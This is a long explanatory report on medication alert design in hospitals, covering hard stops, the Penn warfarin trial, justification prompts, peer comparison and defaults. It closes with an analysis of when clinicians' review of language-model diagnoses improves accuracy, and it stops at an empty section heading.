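If clinicians close even the most serious alerts unread, a hospital can use a hard stop, an alert that blocks the order. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, nearly all overrides of the most severe drug interaction alerts were unjustified, which is a strong argument for hard stops. But a hard stop also delays doctors who have a good reason to place the order, and their patients may need the drug that day.

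### From a required reason to a complete block

The mildest requirement for overriding an alert is giving a reason, which the doctor can type or pick from a menu in a few seconds. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a stricter requirement at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where physicians had to enter a password to override. Entering a password takes more effort than picking a reason, but nobody else checks the decision.

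An alert can also require a fact that would justify the order. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) recommends this for methotrexate tablets, which patients with arthritis take once a week and some cancer patients take daily. ISMP says the software should block a daily order until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis. It calls this a hard stop, although a doctor whose patient has such a diagnosis may not need a third party's approval.

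*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes even stricter alerts, which doctors can override only after a call to a pharmacist or specialist. Complete blocks allow no override, so the doctor must change the order.

Some complete blocks are physical. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is nearly always fatal if injected into the spinal fluid instead of a vein, and ISMP counts more than 130 wrong-route cases worldwide. ISMP tells hospitals to supply the drug in a small infusion bag, which holds too much liquid for a spinal injection, and it knows of no accidental spinal injection from such a bag.

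### The warfarin trial in Philadelphia

In August 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomized trial of a near-complete block on prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the team randomly assigned 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to two groups. In one group, anyone who ordered both drugs together, or ordered one for a patient already on the other, saw a message that the software could not process the order. The prescriber could get around the block by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist.

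The control group kept the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned prescribers who had ordered both drugs. The trial therefore compared a block with a telephone warning. The main difference was that prescribers who met the block had to phone the pharmacist themselves if they still wanted both drugs.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

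| | Block | Usual practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts analyzed | 194 | 148 |
| Did not reorder within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered within 10 minutes | 83 | 128 |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), an effect on prescribing that few other changes to alerts have matched.

But four patients in the block group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, about a month before its planned end, and the hospitals abandoned the block, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

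The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the block would obviously help, so withholding it from the control group would be unethical, Strom told HealthExec. It let the trial go ahead only if someone monitored patients for harm, and the monitoring found the problem in the group with the block.

Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine said that none of the four came to harm, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The board did not need to wait for an injury, because three days without treatment can be dangerous for someone with a serious infection or a clot.

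### Why the block was unsafe although it worked

The trial counted a response as desired if the prescriber did not reorder within 10 minutes. This measure could not distinguish prescribers who chose a safer drug from those who meant to phone the pharmacist and forgot. Strom thought the delays likely happened because clinicians got distracted and forgot to call. If so, the trial probably counted some of its worst outcomes as desired responses.

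The block also seems to have interrupted many existing treatments. Of the 83 reorders in the block group, 78 were for warfarin. Hospital doctors often order warfarin one day at a time because the dose depends on the latest INR, so many of the blocked orders may have been for that evening's dose of a drug the patient had taken for years.

A rough calculation shows how few delays it takes to cancel the benefit. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have stopped an order, so the block stopped about 85 more. Pharmacy Times' *Warfarin Prescribed Despite Potentially Serious Interactions with Other Medications* cites a study of older warfarin patients in which those hospitalized for bleeding in the upper gut were almost four times as likely as other patients to have recently received the antibiotic. Suppose that 0.1% of warfarin patients would bleed seriously during a short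 course of a harmless antibiotic, and 0.4% during a course of this one. Stopping 85 combinations would then prevent

85 × (0.004 − 0.001) ≈ 0.26 serious bleeds

But four patients waited for treatment. If each delay carried more than about a 6% chance of equally serious harm (0.26 / 4), the block did more harm than good. The 0.1% is an assumption, but regular INR tests in hospital should make the true benefit even smaller. David Bates, who wrote the editorial published with the trial, similarly considered the delay a greater risk than the interaction for the patients who waited for the antibiotic, which is the best drug for some serious infections.

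Alerts that don't block orders can also change prescribing for the worse. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that most alerts helped but also cited a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

### The wider evidence on hard stops

Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in 2018. Process measures, such as whether doctors ordered the right test, improved in 88% of the studies that reported them, and health outcomes improved in 79%. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reverses the two figures. Its more detailed counts are less favorable, with care delivery improving in 11 of 15 studies and patients' health improving in only half of the studies that measured it. Improvements included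 fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

Four studies compared a hard stop with an alert that clinicians could override by entering a reason, and the hard stop worked better in three. In the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, the two worked equally well, and both were better than no alert. In one of the four studies, a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved more money than the weaker alert. None compared how often patients were harmed, so the review shows that hard stops change what clinicians do, but not that they are safer than weaker alerts. Hospitals may also be less likely to publish results for hard stops they withdrew.

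*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers a far larger set of records, 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that software at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the physician had to do | Flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise, or document a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
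| Mandatory | Revise | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The 96.91% figure was almost guaranteed, because the software would not issue a prescription with a mandatory-level alert until the physician revised it. The gap between warnings and reminders is more informative, but the hospital had assigned different kinds of error to each level. Dose and quantity errors mostly triggered warnings, while the hospital had downgraded mismatches with the recorded diagnosis to reminders. Physicians dropped or replaced 67.8% of the prescriptions with dose errors and 1.7% of those with a mismatched diagnosis. A wrong dose is easy to correct, whereas a mismatch may only mean that the physician didn't record every diagnosis. The regression left out alert level, so it can't separate the effect of the level from the effect of the error type.

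Physicians will usually fix an obvious slip without a block, as alerts for one nasal spray show. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray of mometasone, a steroid, in each nostril, but the hospital's ordering software filled in the adult dose of two. The checking software treated the "2" as the total for both nostrils and raised no alarm. After pharmacists corrected the rule in April, it flagged 3,022 of these prescriptions in May, up from two to four a month before. Over the year, 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions were never issued. If all of these alerts were warnings, as most dose-error alerts were, excluding them lowers the success rate of warnings from 54% to 43%.

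The Philadelphia trial is better evidence of what a block does, since both groups were ordering the same two drugs. The Shanghai hospital could run a similar test by randomly assigning physicians to the warning level or the mandatory level for the same error. It would also need to track patients' outcomes, because the Shanghai study did not record whether stopping a prescription helped them.

### How blocks fail

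Designers can't foresee every legitimate exception. The Philadelphia team exempted patients taking the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, but a prescriber using it to treat an infection had to phone the pharmacy. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year received both drugs at the two hospitals, sometimes for good reason. When an exception is missing, the prescriber has to rely on that call, which may be slow at night or when the line is busy.

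Clinicians who find a block unreasonable look for ways around it. In one study that Powers and colleagues reviewed, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the block's threshold. In another, a hospital required doctors to state the aim of treatment before it would accept a chemotherapy note. Doctors avoided the template, and the aim appeared in the records no more often than before. Many doctors also clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even if that made their notes contradictory.

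False data can do more damage than an override. If a doctor falsely enters "*Pneumocystis* prevention" to release an order, the next doctor may believe it, and software may use it in other checks. An override at least leaves a record that someone went against the advice. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022), in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, attribute workarounds to mismatches between the designed workflow and the one clinicians prefer, and warn that workarounds often endanger patients. ISMP advises hospitals to include physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care*. The better-accepted blocks in the Yale review had usually been revised several times with their users, and one team attributed its block's acceptance to how rarely it fired.

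A block that requires a second approval also moves part of the decision to a pharmacist, who may know less about the patient and has her own alerts to clear. In Shanghai, when a pharmacist was online, a physician who disagreed with a warning had to send her the reasons. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription anyway. Only 1,384 flagged prescriptions went through this review, and pharmacists didn't answer in time for 295 of them (21%). They approved 868 of the rest and rejected 220. Physicians refused to accept 60 of the rejections, and 58 of those prescriptions were still issued.

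The two hospitals made opposite choices about what happens when nobody acts. In Philadelphia the order stayed blocked, so a forgotten phone call left a patient untreated. In Shanghai the prescription went through, which avoided delay but left it unchecked when the pharmacist was busy. Thirty seconds is enough for a pharmacist to spot a tenfold overdose but hardly enough to read a chart.

### When a block is defensible

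A block is easiest to defend when almost no one has a legitimate reason to place the order, the harm is grave, and the few exceptions can get through quickly. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The table applies the same conditions to methotrexate and the warfarin combination.

| | Daily methotrexate tablets without a cancer diagnosis | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
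|---|---|---|
| Legitimate exceptions | Almost none | Fairly common |
| Harm if the order goes through | Can be fatal within weeks | Bleeding, often preventable with INR tests and a lower warfarin dose |
| Harm from a short delay | Usually slight | Can be serious |
| Escape route | Confirm a cancer diagnosis | Phone a pharmacist |

Methotrexate meets all the conditions. A doctor may order it daily out of habit, because most drugs are taken daily. When the order is blocked, she will probably recognize the mistake and have no reason to look for a way around the block. A doctor who combines warfarin with the antibiotic, by contrast, may have already considered the interaction, in which case a block only obstructs her.

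The antibiotic usually raises a patient's INR over several days, so a pharmacist has time to review the order after the first dose, but treating the infection may not be able to wait that long. A hospital could therefore allow the first doses and require a review by the next day, so that a forgotten call would no longer leave the patient untreated.

Hospitals whose software can't check for a cancer diagnosis can still block daily methotrexate. In its answers to hospitals' questions, ISMP (2024) suggests deleting "daily" from the drug's list of frequencies, so that a doctor treating cancer has to contact the pharmacy. This is cruder than the diagnosis check because legitimate orders also require a phone call, as in Philadelphia. A cancer hospital would have far more of those orders, so the diagnosis check would suit it better.

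A block can catch errors only on the screen where it appears. PSQH's *ISMP* describes a child who received methotrexate daily for a week because a pharmacist had entered a weekly order into the pharmacy's computer as a daily one. A block on the doctor's screen could not have caught that mistake, and retail pharmacies also receive prescriptions from outside systems they don't control. ISMP therefore wants the same hard stop in pharmacy software. It has recommended the hospital safeguards since 2014, and PSQH's *Call to Action* reports that more hospitals have adopted them. But accidental daily dosing is still on the 2026 list in ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*.

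## Written justification, peer comparison and other alternatives to pop-ups

A hospital that considers a block too risky can leave the decision to the doctor but let colleagues see it. A doctor can dismiss an ordinary pop-up with a click, and usually nobody finds out. If other clinicians will read her reason in the chart, or if she regularly sees how she compares with her peers, a careless override could hurt her reputation. In principle, this should deter careless overrides more than careful ones, because a doctor with a good reason can state it.

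Researchers tested the idea on antibiotic prescribing for colds, flu and acute bronchitis. Antibiotics rarely help with these illnesses because viruses cause most of them. Earlier campaigns had mostly tried to educate doctors. The protocol of the main trial, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that education can achieve little if doctors already know the guidelines and prescribe antibiotics anyway.

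### The antibiotic trial in Boston and Los Angeles

Meeker and colleagues published the trial's results in 2016. They randomly assigned 47 primary care practices, with 248 clinicians, to receive one or more of three interventions, or none. All the clinicians received education about the guidelines.

"Suggested alternatives" was a list of other treatments and patient leaflets that appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email that compared each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the best performers' rates.

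With "accountable justification", the clinician saw a summary of the guidelines and a box for typing a reason, which would go into the patient's chart. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review of research on peer influence, describes the version in the team's pilot study. If the clinician typed nothing, the chart would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who canceled the antibiotic did not have to give a reason, and the prompt did not appear for patients with certain chronic illnesses.

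The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic. Changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| | Start | Month 18 | Change | Change relative to control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | −11.0 | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −16.0 | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −18.1 | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
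| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −16.3 | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Accountable justification and peer comparison had statistically significant effects, but suggested alternatives did not. However, the estimated effects of peer comparison and suggested alternatives were almost the same, so the trial is poor evidence that peer comparison works better than suggested alternatives.

Prescribing also fell by 11 percentage points in the control group, possibly because of the education or because the clinicians had volunteered for a study of their prescribing. Without a control group, accountable justification would have appeared to reduce prescribing by 18 points instead of 7.

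The trial can't show how much of the effect came from clinicians' concern for their reputation. The justification prompt also reminded them of the guidelines and made them type, and the trial had no group that typed reasons colleagues wouldn't see. Ordinary override menus also require a reason, but they don't seem to make prescribers accept more alerts. That makes reputation a plausible explanation, although those menus mostly accompany other kinds of alerts.

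The pilot had found no clear effect. Persell and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same three interventions and compared 3,276 visits in the year before with 3,099 during the study year. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all the clinicians, but none of the interventions was significantly related to it. A review of similar studies, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, gives an odds ratio of 0.98 for the pilot, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29. That interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of prescribing, so the pilot doesn't contradict the larger trial.

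### What lasted after the trial

Linder and colleagues followed the practices for 12 months after the interventions ended and reported the results in 2017. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing. The last two columns show how many percentage points each group's rate was below the control group's.

| | At the end | 12 months later | Gap at the end | Gap 12 months later |
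|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 | 5.5 |

After a year, only the peer comparison group was still significantly below the control group. Accountable justification had lost about 80% of its advantage. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts stopped, whereas peer comparison had not relied on prompts and may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

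That explanation doesn't fit suggested alternatives as well. That intervention also relied on prompts, but prescribing in its group rose by only 1.4 points, about the same as the 1.5-point rise after peer comparison. Peer comparison did best a year later partly because its group already had the lowest prescribing rate when the interventions ended.

Debra Goff, an infectious disease pharmacist who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP that the effect of peer comparison probably lasted because physicians are competitive and "public shaming works". But clinicians got their results by email, so any shame was mostly private. Feedback had no lasting benefit in an earlier trial at 18 pediatric practices, described in *Docs Need Feedback to Keep Good Prescribing Habits*. Doctors prescribed fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics while they received regular feedback, then more again once it stopped.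 Linder and colleagues advise institutions to consider continuing such interventions long term.

### Letters to high prescribers

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Nudge vs superbugs* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which Australia's Chief Medical Officer sent letters to family doctors who prescribed many antibiotics. The most effective letter, which included a graph comparing the doctor's prescribing with that of peers, reduced prescriptions by 12.3% over the first six months, while a letter with only educational material reduced them by 3.2%. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the comparison, although doctors who get such a letter from the government may worry about being investigated as well as about their standing among colleagues.

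In a US trial, Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, sent letters to the physicians who prescribed the most quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to people with dementia despite its risks. Medicare told them that their prescribing was high and under review, and sent a control group an unrelated letter. Columbia Mailman School reports that the warnings safely reduced prescribing among patients with dementia. The trial covered about 5,000 physicians and hundreds of thousands of patients, so it is much better evidence on safety than smaller trials.

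It may also matter whom clinicians are compared with. *Feasibility of a low-intensity intervention to improve antimicrobial use in outpatient settings* (Wilson, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested quarterly reports comparing each prescriber with the average in 12 Veterans Affairs clinics. A prescriber who learns that she is better than average may see no reason to improve. Meeker and colleagues avoided this by comparing clinicians with the best performers, but a doctor with unusually sick patients may consider that standard unfair and ignore it.

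### Sending the alert to a pharmacist

A hospital can also send the alert to someone other than the prescriber. Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs using 22 studies in which researchers had checked charts to see whether the prescription changed. Prescribers accepted an average of 38.7% of advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of advice that reached them in other ways (p = 0.026). Tailoring alerts to the roles of pharmacists and prescribers was the only change that appeared to help; sorting pop-ups by severity and adding shortcuts for common corrections did not.

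Only seven of the 22 studies tested an alternative to pop-ups. Four sent alerts to a pharmacist, usually about antibiotic choice or doses for patients with poor kidney function. Two used fax or mail, and one let the prescriber decide when to run the check. The studies also covered different hospitals and drugs, so the 23-point gap doesn't show what a hospital would gain by rerouting its own alerts.

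Hussain and colleagues suggest that prescribers accept advice more easily from a polite colleague than from a pop-up in red capital letters. Prescribers may also think more clearly about a patient when someone else handles the drug check. Pharmacists can also discard irrelevant alerts before anyone calls the doctor.

Discarding alerts can raise the acceptance rate without changing more prescriptions if researchers count only the advice that reaches the doctor. Hiding alerts had this effect in the Utah data. The doctor would still have fewer interruptions.

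Acceptance rates also depend on how acceptance is measured. Three studies in the review measured it both by clicks in the alert window and by later changes in the chart. The click and chart rates were 26% and 41% in one study, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third. Chart review counts doctors who close the window and then lower the dose, but it also counts those who would have lowered it without the alert. If a hospital judges pop-ups by clicks and pharmacists by charts, the pharmacists will look better even if both work equally well.

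The randomized sepsis trial at MetroHealth is stronger evidence for involving pharmacists. Patients got antibiotics sooner when alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists. But the unanswered reviews in Shanghai suggest that pharmacists can be overloaded too.

### Changing the default

A default is the option that takes effect unless the clinician changes it. It can prevent a mistake without an alert, because a busy doctor who accepts it gets the safer option. Wang (2026) followed the outpatient departments of a Chinese hospital from October 2022 to July 2026. The hospital introduced one default that filled in a low dose and another that moved the routes recommended in the drug's package insert to the top of the menu.

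Dose errors fell immediately by 39.3% (95% confidence interval, 12% to 58%) and route errors by 46.3% (21% to 64%). To estimate these changes and what followed, Wang used an interrupted time series, which compares the trends before and after a change:

log(errors / prescriptions) = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the change

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 afterward. β₁ is the original trend, β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the trend.

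After the immediate fall, route errors rose by about 2.5% a month and dose errors by 0.9%. At those rates, route errors would return to their old level after about 25 months (ln(1/0.537) / ln(1.025)), and dose errors after about 56.

The defaults look less effective when compared with the earlier trend. The published figures imply that route errors had been falling by about 2.6% a month before the change, and dose errors by about 5%. If those falls had continued without the defaults, route errors would have been just as low after about 12 months, and dose errors after about eight. But a fall of 5% a month is hard to sustain, and the study had no comparison group. The change in trend was also no longer statistically significant after Wang adjusted for the seasons. The defaults probably helped at first, but the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasted.

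Defaults also need checking for the errors they introduce. A doctor who accepts a low default dose may undertreat a patient who needs more, and a count of doses outside the normal range would not include this error. A default can also be too high, like the adult nasal spray dose that the Shanghai hospital's software filled in for children.

### The UCLA antipsychotic alert

A UCLA trial combined a default with information about risk. When a clinician prescribed an antipsychotic for a patient with dementia, an alert gave the risk of death and linked to advice for caregivers on managing behavior without drugs. If the clinician went ahead, the software filled in a lower dose and a shorter course. The trial appeared in the Journal of the American Geriatrics Society as *An Electronic Health Record “Nudge” to Reduce Antipsychotic Medication Prescribing*.

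According to UCLA Health's *Can digital alerts curb antipsychotic prescribing in dementia care?*, the trial ran for 19 months with 146 clinicians and 139 patients. The alert did not significantly reduce prescribing overall. It had a larger effect on clinicians who usually prescribed more antipsychotics, and the lead author, Catherine Sarkisian, suggests aiming future alerts at them. Her suggestion makes sense because clinicians who rarely prescribe these drugs have little room to cut back, and the Medicare letters also worked on high prescribers. But the trial had fewer patients than clinicians, so it is weak evidence about any subgroup.

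The trial is also weak evidence on safety. The researchers found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays, deaths or substitute sedatives. But if each group had about 70 patients and 10% of them would normally die, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates would extend about 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so a trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of deaths. Clinicians rarely used the caregiver handout, so the trial also provides little evidence on whether better advice on alternatives would have reduced prescribing.

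### The Stockholm kidney disease alerts

The Stockholm trial was far larger and had a clearer negative result. *Study protocol of the ALMA-CKD trial* (Andersson-Emad, Thunholm and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to improve the detection and treatment of chronic kidney disease in primary care. The software searched patients' records for gaps in care, such as the lack of a recent kidney test for a patient with diabetes, and suggested a test or a drug to the doctor.

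*CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening* (Créon, 2026) reports results from 65 centers, some of which used alerts for chronic kidney disease (CKD). Among about 37,000 patients due for a creatinine test, which measures how well the kidneys filter blood, 62% were tested at centers with the alerts and 65% at the others. For albumin in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage, the figures were 42% and 44%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The alerts also did not clearly improve repeat testing, diagnosis, referral or treatment.

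A trial with 37,000 patients sounds very precise, but the researchers randomized centers, and the centers differed widely. Créon gives a range for creatinine testing of about 27% to 84% in *CKD Alert Design May Limit Clinician Action* (2026). For 65 centers, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 12 points. The standard error of the difference would then be roughly

12 × √(1/32 + 1/33) ≈ 3 points

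and the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 3. The alerts could have had a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

Créon considers alert fatigue a plausible reason. The alert appeared while the doctor was dealing with the patient's reason for the visit, and someone still had to order the test and the patient had to be willing to take it. The wide variation between centers suggests that local routines matter more than the alert. A center where a nurse orders yearly tests for every patient with diabetes may not need an alert.

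HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) reports similar results from a Chinese trial of 3,390 patients at 30 centers. Decision support software for chronic kidney disease did not change doctors' behavior or patients' outcomes over six months. Kidney specialists had trained the doctors in both groups, which may have left less for the software to improve.

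Other studies from 2026 had better results. Halpern (2026), in *How Lab-Based Risk Flags Help Overcome Clinical Inertia in CKD*, interviewed Navdeep Tangri, a kidney specialist at the University of Manitoba, about a project that flagged high-risk patients and gave physicians feedback every quarter. Physicians prescribed more of the recommended treatment. The feedback may have helped, and so may the small share of patients flagged, about three in ten. Consultant360 describes a randomized trial by Lauffenburger and colleagues in which alerts and other tools based on behavioral science led doctors at one academic center to stop more potentially inappropriate drugs for older adults. Behavioral designs can therefore work inside the record system, but a hospital should test its own version before relying on it.

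### Recoded diagnoses

Doctors can avoid a justification prompt by changing the diagnosis. Suppose they see 100 patients with bronchitis and give 20 of them antibiotics. If they record 10 of those 20 as having sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate, the measured antibiotic rate for bronchitis falls from 20% to 11% (10 of 90), although the same number of patients get antibiotics. The false diagnoses also stay in the patients' charts.

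In their pilot, Persell and colleagues also tracked the diagnoses that doctors might have switched to, and the results are somewhat reassuring. Widespread recoding should have raised the prescribing rate for those diagnoses, but it fell from 50.3% to 44.7% for sinusitis and sore throat, and from 40.2% to 25.3% for other respiratory diagnoses and symptoms. Across all categories, it fell from 38.7% to 24.2%. A general decline could still have hidden some recoding, so a hospital that uses such a prompt should track antibiotic prescribing for all respiratory illnesses together.

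### Applying social pressure to interaction alerts

Social pressure can also discourage justified exceptions. A doctor who suspects early pneumonia in a frail patient with bronchitis may withhold an antibiotic because she doesn't want to explain herself or lower her ranking. This risk is fairly small for colds and bronchitis, which rarely need antibiotics. It is greater for drug interaction alerts, because many overrides of those alerts are correct.

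Suppose social pressure stops 70% of unjustified decisions and 20% of justified ones (both rates are invented). If perhaps 10 of every 100 antibiotic prescriptions for these illnesses are justified, the pressure would prevent 63 unnecessary prescriptions and 2 necessary ones, a ratio of about 32 to 1. In the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. The same pressure on 100 of those overrides would stop 28 inappropriate ones and 12 appropriate ones, a ratio of only about 2 to 1. Some of those 12 patients might go without a drug they need that day, whereas a patient with a cold can usually come back if it gets worse.

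Ranking doctors by override rate would be a particularly bad form of peer comparison. An oncologist or transplant specialist has to combine risky drugs more often than a family doctor does. She could improve her ranking most easily by accepting alerts she should override. A fairer ranking would use the share of correct responses, or the share of promised monitoring tests that the doctor ordered.

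Peer comparison is also unreliable when each clinician has few cases to score. Even in the antibiotic study, the 7,489 follow-up visits averaged only about 2.5 per clinician per month. A clinician who prescribes inappropriately at 10% of visits would have a perfect score in about three months out of four. Serious medication alerts can be rarer still. In the outpatient kidney study by Cho and colleagues, 40 prescribers received almost half of the 4,120 alerts over three years, or about 50 each, while the other 544 averaged about four. A hospital could give those 40 a useful yearly comparison based on chart reviews, but most of the others would be ranked largely by chance.

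## What alert overrides teach about clinicians reviewing advanced AI

Large language models now give clinicians advice to review, such as a diagnosis or a whole treatment plan. The clinician still makes the final decision, as with most drug alerts, but this advice differs from alerts in ways that affect how her review can go wrong.

| | Drug alert | Language model's diagnosis or plan |
|---|---|---|
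| How often it is right | Often seldom | Usually, for the best systems |
| How it makes its case | A line or two about a drug or a pair of drugs | Several sentences fitted to the patient |
| If the clinician makes no change | Her order goes ahead | Her plan stands if the model only comments on it, but the model's plan stands if the model wrote the draft |
| How she can check it | Look up one or two facts, such as the latest INR | Think through the whole case again |

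### From dismissing good warnings to accepting bad advice

Physicians in the Seoul emergency department would have been right at least 91% of the time if they had dismissed every alert unread. Similarly, if 91% of a language model's recommendations were sound, a clinician who accepted them all unread would be right 91% of the time. In both situations, clinicians learn that reading seldom changes their answer, so they stop reading. The Seoul physicians missed the few good warnings as a result, while clinicians using the language model would act on its few bad recommendations.

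Wrong advice from a language model is also harder to recognize than a wrong alert. A doctor can often refute an interaction alert with one fact, such as that the patient has taken both drugs for years. A model may support a wrong diagnosis with the patient's own symptoms, and the doctor may have to think of a better diagnosis to reject it. If the model has already drafted the plan, rejecting it takes more work than accepting it, because the doctor has to write a new plan instead of clicking once.

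But the reversal does not happen when a model only comments on a plan the clinician has already made, because ignoring the comment is still the easiest response.

### When a reviewer improves on the system

A clinician's review makes the final decisions more accurate than the system's own only if she is right more often than the system in the cases where they disagree. If she sometimes changes her mind after seeing the advice, the cases that count are the ones where she still disagrees:

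accuracy after review = system's accuracy + (correct overrides − wrong overrides) / all cases

The table applies this to 1,000 invented cases. Alone, the clinician would get 700 right. When she and the system disagree, she keeps her own answer in 80% of the cases where she is right and in 20% of those where the system is right. For simplicity, they give the same answer when both are wrong.

| | Weak system | Strong system |
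|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 540 | 670 |
| Only the clinician right | 160 | 30 |
| Only the system right | 60 | 230 |
| Both wrong | 240 | 70 |
| System alone gets right | 600 | 900 |
| Correct overrides | 128 | 24 |
| Wrong overrides | 12 | 46 |
| Right after review | 716 | 878 |

Her review of the weak system produces better decisions than either of them would make alone. When she applies the same judgment to the strong system, the number of right answers falls from 900 to 878, which is still far more than the 700 she would get without help. To improve on the strong system, she would have to be at least 7.7 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one (230 / 30), and she is only four times as likely.

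This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. Her review is still worth having if the 24 errors she catches would, on average, each do more than about twice as much harm as each of the 46 she introduces. That could easily be true of a clinician who catches mainly tenfold overdoses.

Trials with real physicians fit the strong case better than the weak one. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarizes a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. These physicians did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found similar results in 2026, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician.

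### Microsoft's simulated cases

The gap between system and physician can be much wider. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

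These averages don't show who was right when the physicians and the system disagreed, but they set limits. The system missed 17% of the hard cases, so only the physicians were right in at most 17%. At that maximum, only the system was right in 64%, and a physician reviewing its answers would have to be at least 3.8 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one (64 / 17). If the physicians' errors were unrelated to the system's, only the physicians would be right in about 6% of cases and only the system in 53%, and the ratio would have to be nearly nine.

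Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone, whereas such cases normally go to specialists or teams. Specialists would probably have been right more often when they disagreed with the system. Every hard case also had an established diagnosis, while many patients in a clinic have a minor illness that clears up without one. The benchmark is therefore little help in estimating how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who doesn't have it. A simulated patient's file contains reliable answers to the system's questions, but on a ward someone has to notice the rash, get a confused patient's history and decide what to write down. The simulation did not measure treatment or patients' outcomes, and Microsoft plans a study with real patients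 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel have tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between triage and admission. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on invented patients, but clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the cases used in the test.

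### A traffic-light adviser in Nairobi

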